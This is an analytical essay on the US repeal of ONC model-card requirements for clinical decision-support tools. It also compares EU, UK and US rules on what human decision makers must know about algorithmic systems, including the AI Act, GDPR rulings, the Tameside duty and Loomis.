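ONC proposed repealing the model cards in December 2025 as part of a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). The final rule removes only 14, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. The final rule still repeals the model cards, as well as a duty on companies to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

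In the proposal, ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute since the cards appeared in early 2025. It also had no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals and clinicians to find the information valuable when choosing or using a tool.

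This is weak evidence that nobody used the cards. They had existed for less than a year, and ONC cited no survey of hospitals or count of how many cards were opened. Its statement that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards came from a letter by the software companies' trade group, whose members had to produce them.

ONC did have usage figures for other functions. The same proposal argued that hospitals already used a feature for reconciling patients' records, citing Epic's report that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications. Companies that can count reconciled medications could presumably count how often users open a card. HTI-1 had also required companies to report some measures of how hospitals used their software, but ONC announced in April 2025 that it would enforce only the measure about apps.

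ONC's second argument was that the benefits had not appeared. When it issued HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025 it had found no research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI. But one year was too short to test a ten-year forecast, because a hospital that reads a card in January must still compare products, sign a contract, install the new model and treat enough patients to see a difference.

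Getting this wrong would be expensive. ONC valued the savings from its whole proposal, including the removal of 34 criteria, at $1.53 billion in perpetuity at a 7 percent discount rate. Spread evenly over ten years and discounted at the same rate, the $3 billion sepsis estimate would be worth about $2.1 billion. That estimate was an upper limit and may have been far too hopeful. Still, the cards would have had to achieve only part of it, for this one use, to be worth more than their share of the savings from repeal.

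Companies also complained that many other technology firms sold similar tools without having to meet the same requirements. ONC accepted that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar products alike. The complaint is fair, but Congress could resolve it either by extending the requirements to every firm or by ending them. ONC also cited President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so the repeal would have suited the administration's policy regardless of how often clinicians read the cards.

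In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The new savings estimate of $1.55 billion again covers the whole rule (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

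### Comments for and against

A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed the repeal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, and that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and look after safety. A doctor who never opens a card may still benefit if a committee has read it and refused to buy the tool.

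The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal whether a system may produce biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by describing its training data. The comparison supports both sides of the debate over whether documentation is useful, because shoppers often ignore nutrition labels, but a hospital dietitian can use them to plan meals for hundreds of patients.

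The software companies were on the other side. In its statement on the final rule, the EHR Association (2026), the trade group whose letter ONC had cited, said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations, but it did not mention the cards. Companies know best what the cards cost to produce, but they are less able to judge whether hospitals found the cards useful, and they have an interest in the answer.

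### What hospitals must now find out for themselves

The repeal takes effect on December 28, 2026. ONC's certification programme will still cover decision support, but companies will no longer need to supply the attributes. Many tools inside record software also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal safeguard for those tools, according to Nonalgorithmic.

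Companies may leave existing cards in place. ONC said in its proposal that it did not expect the changes to alter how companies built functions that certification already covered. But if a company retrains a model without updating its card, the performance entry will describe a version the hospital no longer uses, and a doctor could be worse off with the old figure than with none.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every model update. Hospitals should also monitor the tools themselves and record how often staff override them. A large hospital with an AI committee may be able to do this, but a small one has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can judge the vendor's answers.

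In June 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the health sector already wanted the government's help evaluating AI tools. Days before the final rule, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. ONC thus left hospitals to obtain and check information that many of them wanted others to provide.

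A record of overrides can show officials which AI decisions need careful review. In a Medicare pilot, private companies in six states use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from Texas, where the AI approved 62 percent of requests and review by clinicians raised the share to 84 percent. The clinicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not. The figures do not show who was right in each case, but they give officials a reason to look carefully at requests the AI has not approved. A developer could not have included these figures in a card written before the pilot.

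### Unhelpful facts or badly placed ones

If ONC is right that clinicians hardly ever opened the cards, one explanation is that the information in them wasn't useful. Clinicians have to make decisions about individual patients, while most of the 31 attributes describe a tool's average behaviour. The experiments on AI advice give this explanation some support, because knowing a system's overall accuracy did not reliably help people judge its recommendations.

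But people in *Beyond Confidence Scores* made better decisions when they saw the AI's record on similar earlier cases, so some facts about reliability can help if they concern cases like the one at hand. The model cards contained a few facts that a doctor could apply this way, such as which patients the developer had not designed the tool for, among many that a doctor could not, such as who had funded it.

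The other explanation is that companies put the source attributes where clinicians would not see them. According to HIMSS, a company could show them directly, behind further clicks, or through a link to another page. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!", which suggests that the attributes were not next to the alert.

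The rule also separated choosing a tool from using it. The text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required the software to let "a limited set of identified users" switch on decision-support tools. Those users had good reason to read a whole card once, before choosing a tool, while the doctor who later received the alert needed perhaps three lines of it.

Both explanations predict low use by clinicians, so low use barely helps in choosing between them. If hospitals' purchasing and safety committees had ignored the cards too, that would be stronger evidence against the cards. ONC's remark about administrators suggests it thought the committees had ignored them. But ONC looked only at public evidence, and a committee that reads a card as part of a bid and then rejects the product may leave no public record.

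The cards may also have been too vague or incomplete. An entry such as "validated on hospital data" would help neither a doctor nor a committee, wherever it appeared. ONC's proposal gives no figures on how fully companies had filled in the cards, so readers can't tell whether the list of facts was useless or companies had completed a useful list badly.

For clinicians, there is stronger evidence that the cards were badly placed than that the information on them was useless, because the rule plainly allowed companies to put the cards out of sight. This does not show that moving the cards would have improved care.

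### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest evidence to get would be the companies' software logs, if they record when users open a card. Researchers could compare hospitals whose software shows attributes beside the alert with those where users have to follow a link, and analyze clinicians separately from the staff who select tools. If use stayed near zero even where the attributes were beside the alert, bad placement would probably not be the reason. The logs would need to cover the period before December 28, while every company still has the same duty.

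A hospital could test whether the cards improve decisions by randomly assigning clinicians to see a sepsis alert alone, with a link to the full card, or with three relevant facts beside it. Researchers would compare how often each group acted on false alerts and dismissed true ones, because more people opening the cards would not prove that decisions had improved. If the facts only made clinicians more sceptical, the group shown them would dismiss more true alerts as well as more false ones.

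Suppose clinicians normally dismiss half of false alerts, and the three facts raise this to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 390 false alerts in each group, and more in practice because each clinician would handle several. A busy hospital would produce that many fairly quickly. True alerts are much rarer, so the trial would probably need several hospitals to check that the facts were not causing clinicians to miss sepsis.

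If the three facts helped and the link did not, the problem was where the information was placed. If neither helped, even though the facts were specific and correct, ONC was right about clinicians.

To test committees, researchers could instead give purchasing teams the same set of products, some with complete cards and some with only the vendor's sales material. The set would include a few tools with a known fault, such as training data that left out a large group of the hospital's patients. Researchers would record whether the teams rejected the faulty tools or asked to test them locally first. After the repeal, they could also compare hospitals that demand the attributes in their contracts with those that do not. That comparison would be less reliable, since hospitals that ask for a card are probably more careful in other ways too.

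## What the law requires a decision maker to know

A lender that refuses a loan may owe the applicant an explanation, but whether the employee who refused it had to understand the score is a separate legal question. An employee can send the applicant a correct list of reasons, printed by the software, without knowing what the software predicts. Even an employee who knows the software thoroughly may have no duty to tell the applicant about it. Most of the law concerns what the applicant may find out. The repealed American rule on health software was unusual because the government wrote it for the people making the decisions.

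### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on what a decision maker must know. They apply to high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may put people's health, safety or rights at risk. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups and what data the provider trained it on. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias,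 and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

These articles cover much of what a hiring manager would need to know, but not necessarily the target, meaning the outcome the model was trained to predict. A provider can describe the intended purpose as "ranking applicants by suitability" when the model predicts whom past recruiters would have invited to interview. The Act requires the provider to record what it designed the system to optimise, but this record goes in technical documentation meant for regulators.

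Some providers may not have the information themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The company selling such a system must show that it complies with the Act, but may be unable to get the necessary technical details from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to oversee the system.

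None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers copies sold later, such as one an employer buys in 2029. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

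The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Article 86 lets someone significantly harmed by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it. The amendment did not change the article's start date, so by its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. If they can, an employer must already give an explanation to rejected applicants who ask, even though the provider is not yet required to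 give the employer the instructions needed to write one.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

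SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores.

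The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender about logic the lender did not know. The ruling therefore makes the agency responsible, and does not require the loan officer to learn anything.

The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". The lenders' practice in the German case is a clear example. The Douglas County teams would probably fall outside the ruling if EU law applied to them, because their decisions had no significant association with the scores. Cases in between will be harder to judge, because a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that staff defer to the score.

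In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, might be enough.

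The court also ruled that a company cannot refuse to give an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A customer who pursues the matter may therefore learn more about a score than the phone company's staff know.

Regulators can impose heavy penalties when nobody is meaningfully involved in a decision. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers' accounts automatically and not telling them that it made such decisions. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved. Hennis, who writes for a training firm, adds that an organisation cannot buy human involvement from a supplier. The supplier's documents are evidence about the tool, but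 they don't show whether anyone looked at its output before a driver lost a month's income.

### British safeguards and meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22C, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires an organisation that makes a significant automated decision to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

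None of the four safeguards in Article 22C applies once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A rejected tenancy applicant can contest the decision under that article if software alone made it using a score, but not if a letting agent considered the score and then refused the tenancy, even if the score strongly influenced the agent. The rule makes sense if the agent can catch the software's mistakes, which Green disputes.

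The Act does not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets a more demanding test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this test, the person should have authority to change the decision, take the relevant data into account, and have enough training to understand "the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". These conditions should hold for every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

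On that test, an agent who signs without understanding the system is not meaningfully involved, so the applicant gets the safeguards back. But the letting company makes the first assessment of its own agent, and it has a reason to conclude that the agent was meaningfully involved. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) describes evidence that the regulator gathered from more than 30 employers. Most of the employers said that they used automated tools only to support decisions, but many of the tools were in practice making decisions without meaningful human involvement, which a rejected candidate would have little way of knowing.

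The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if no human being has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The rules would therefore not apply if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the decision.

### The duty to ask about the tool

British public bodies also have duties under common law, which judges develop through their rulings. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that one of these duties already requires a public body to find out about an AI system before relying on it.

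The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. The Education Secretary ordered it to adopt the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the Education Secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Education Secretary knew that teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but had not established whether the council could select pupils acceptably without them.

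Huq applies the same reasoning to AI. When a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should ask whether the tool is reliable and whether it is suitable, meaning that it helps answer the question the official must decide under the statute. How much the authority must ask depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool.

Homelessness decisions show how this could work. An English council must find accommodation for certain homeless people in "priority need", which includes people who are vulnerable because of old age, illness or disability. *Clarke v RB of Greenwich* (Monty, 2026), a county court judgment, quotes the Supreme Court's test that the applicant must be "significantly more vulnerable than ordinarily vulnerable as a result of being homeless."

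Suppose a council uses a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. A physically healthy man with a severe learning disability gets a low score, and the housing officer refuses him because of it. The score may forecast admissions very well, but the officer has answered the wrong question, because the man might never go to hospital and still be unable to find food or avoid people who exploit him.

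Now suppose the council buys another tool, which predicts the result of a full vulnerability assessment, and the supplier says it is 80 percent accurate. In a test on 200 applicants, 60 were vulnerable. The tool flagged 40 people, 30 of them correctly. It classified 160 of the 200 correctly, as the supplier said, but it missed 30 of the 60 vulnerable applicants. Those 30 made up 19 percent of the 160 people it did not flag. An officer who knows only the 80 percent figure might refuse all 160 without a closer look.

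The duty falls on the council, so one team could investigate the tool for all the housing officers, but the officers would still need to know what the team found. Judges also expect officials to keep an open mind about each case, so an officer could not lawfully refuse everyone with a low score automatically.

However, courts give authorities wide discretion. In a case about where to rebury Richard III, judges held that the authority decides how far to inquire, and that a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the necessary information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the test can become more demanding without being changed, because the more an official relies on a tool, the less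 rational it is to know nothing about its reliability.

The two approaches would probably lead to the same result for a council that asked nothing. They might lead to different results for a council that read the supplier's 80 percent figure and stopped there. A court using the existing test could accept that as a poor but rational inquiry, while a court applying Craig's stricter review would have more reason to look for the missed cases. Huq's argument is easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new standard. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* also notes that claimants have used the *Tameside* duty successfully in several fields, including homelessness.

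Public bodies can also have a duty under equality law to check a system for bias. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without trying to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The judges understood why, but held that the confidentiality did not relieve the police of their own duty.

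A council that asks the right questions may still get no answers from its supplier. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the risks. The committee calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so. A British version of Article 13 would fit that proposal, since it would give councils a right to some of the facts they need.

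### Warnings for judges in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't check how it had calculated the scores. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It noted that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the scores, though not how they were weighted.

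The court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required future reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- the company keeps the weighting of the factors secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk
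- its developers had designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing

These are good topics, but a judge mostly learns from the warnings what is unknown. A judge who reads that some studies raised questions about minority offenders cannot work out whether an 80 percent estimate should be 75 or 55 percent. Every score comes with the same warnings, so they do not help a judge tell a misleading score from a sound one. The court could have forbidden the use of COMPAS until somebody had tested it in Wisconsin, and that test would have produced the missing figure.

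Later American cases have helped the people affected more than decision makers. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers take their school district to trial over a secret formula it used to rate them and could use to dismiss them. The district did not check the scores itself, and would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score because that could change everyone else's. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the facial recognition system that had picked him out, including its error rates.

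Some federal rules affect what a decision maker knows. Lenders must tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, so the lender has to be able to identify those reasons, but the loan officer need not know them before refusing. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to train the people who operate "high-impact" AI to interpret its output. That instruction does not apply to state courts or county child-protection teams.

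### Signing without knowing

The table shows what each set of rules requires the decision maker to know, and whether that person must be able to reject the output.

| Rules | Target | Data | Logic | Performance | Power to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Intended purpose only | When appropriate | Enough to interpret the output | Accuracy and known risks | Yes |
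| EU GDPR after the two rulings | No | No | No, but the person affected can ask | No | Yes, or the decision may count as automated |
| UK GDPR with the ICO's draft guidance | Not mentioned | The data behind the decision | Yes | Limitations and risks | Yes |
| *Tameside* duty, as Huq reads it | Yes | If needed to judge reliability | If needed to judge reliability | Yes | Yes, under the separate rule about an open mind |
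| *Loomis* | Warning about intended use | Warning about missing local validation | Warning that the weights are secret | Warning about possible bias | Yes |

All five regimes expect the decision maker to be able to reject the output, but only Huq's reading of *Tameside* clearly covers what the system was trained to predict. The developers of the American health care tool could have met most of the other requirements by reporting its accuracy and describing its purpose as finding patients with complex needs, without telling doctors that it predicted costs.

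The gap is widest in Wisconsin, where a judge who knows nothing about COMPAS beyond the warnings can still pass a lawful sentence, provided that other reasons support it. In Britain, if the ICO keeps its draft test, the Article 22C safeguards should apply when the person who signs off a decision is uninformed, but the person affected first has to find out how little the signatory knew. Public bodies also risk a *Tameside* challenge, but private employers do not, because the *Tameside* duty applies only to public decisions.

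In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling can help an applicant when staff follow a score almost automatically, but not when a recruiter gives the score some weight without understanding it. From December 2027, employers will have to have a competent person oversee any new high-risk system, and can be fined if they don't. But the AI Act does not cancel a decision just because the reviewer was not competent, and if the employer's software is old enough, the duty may never apply.
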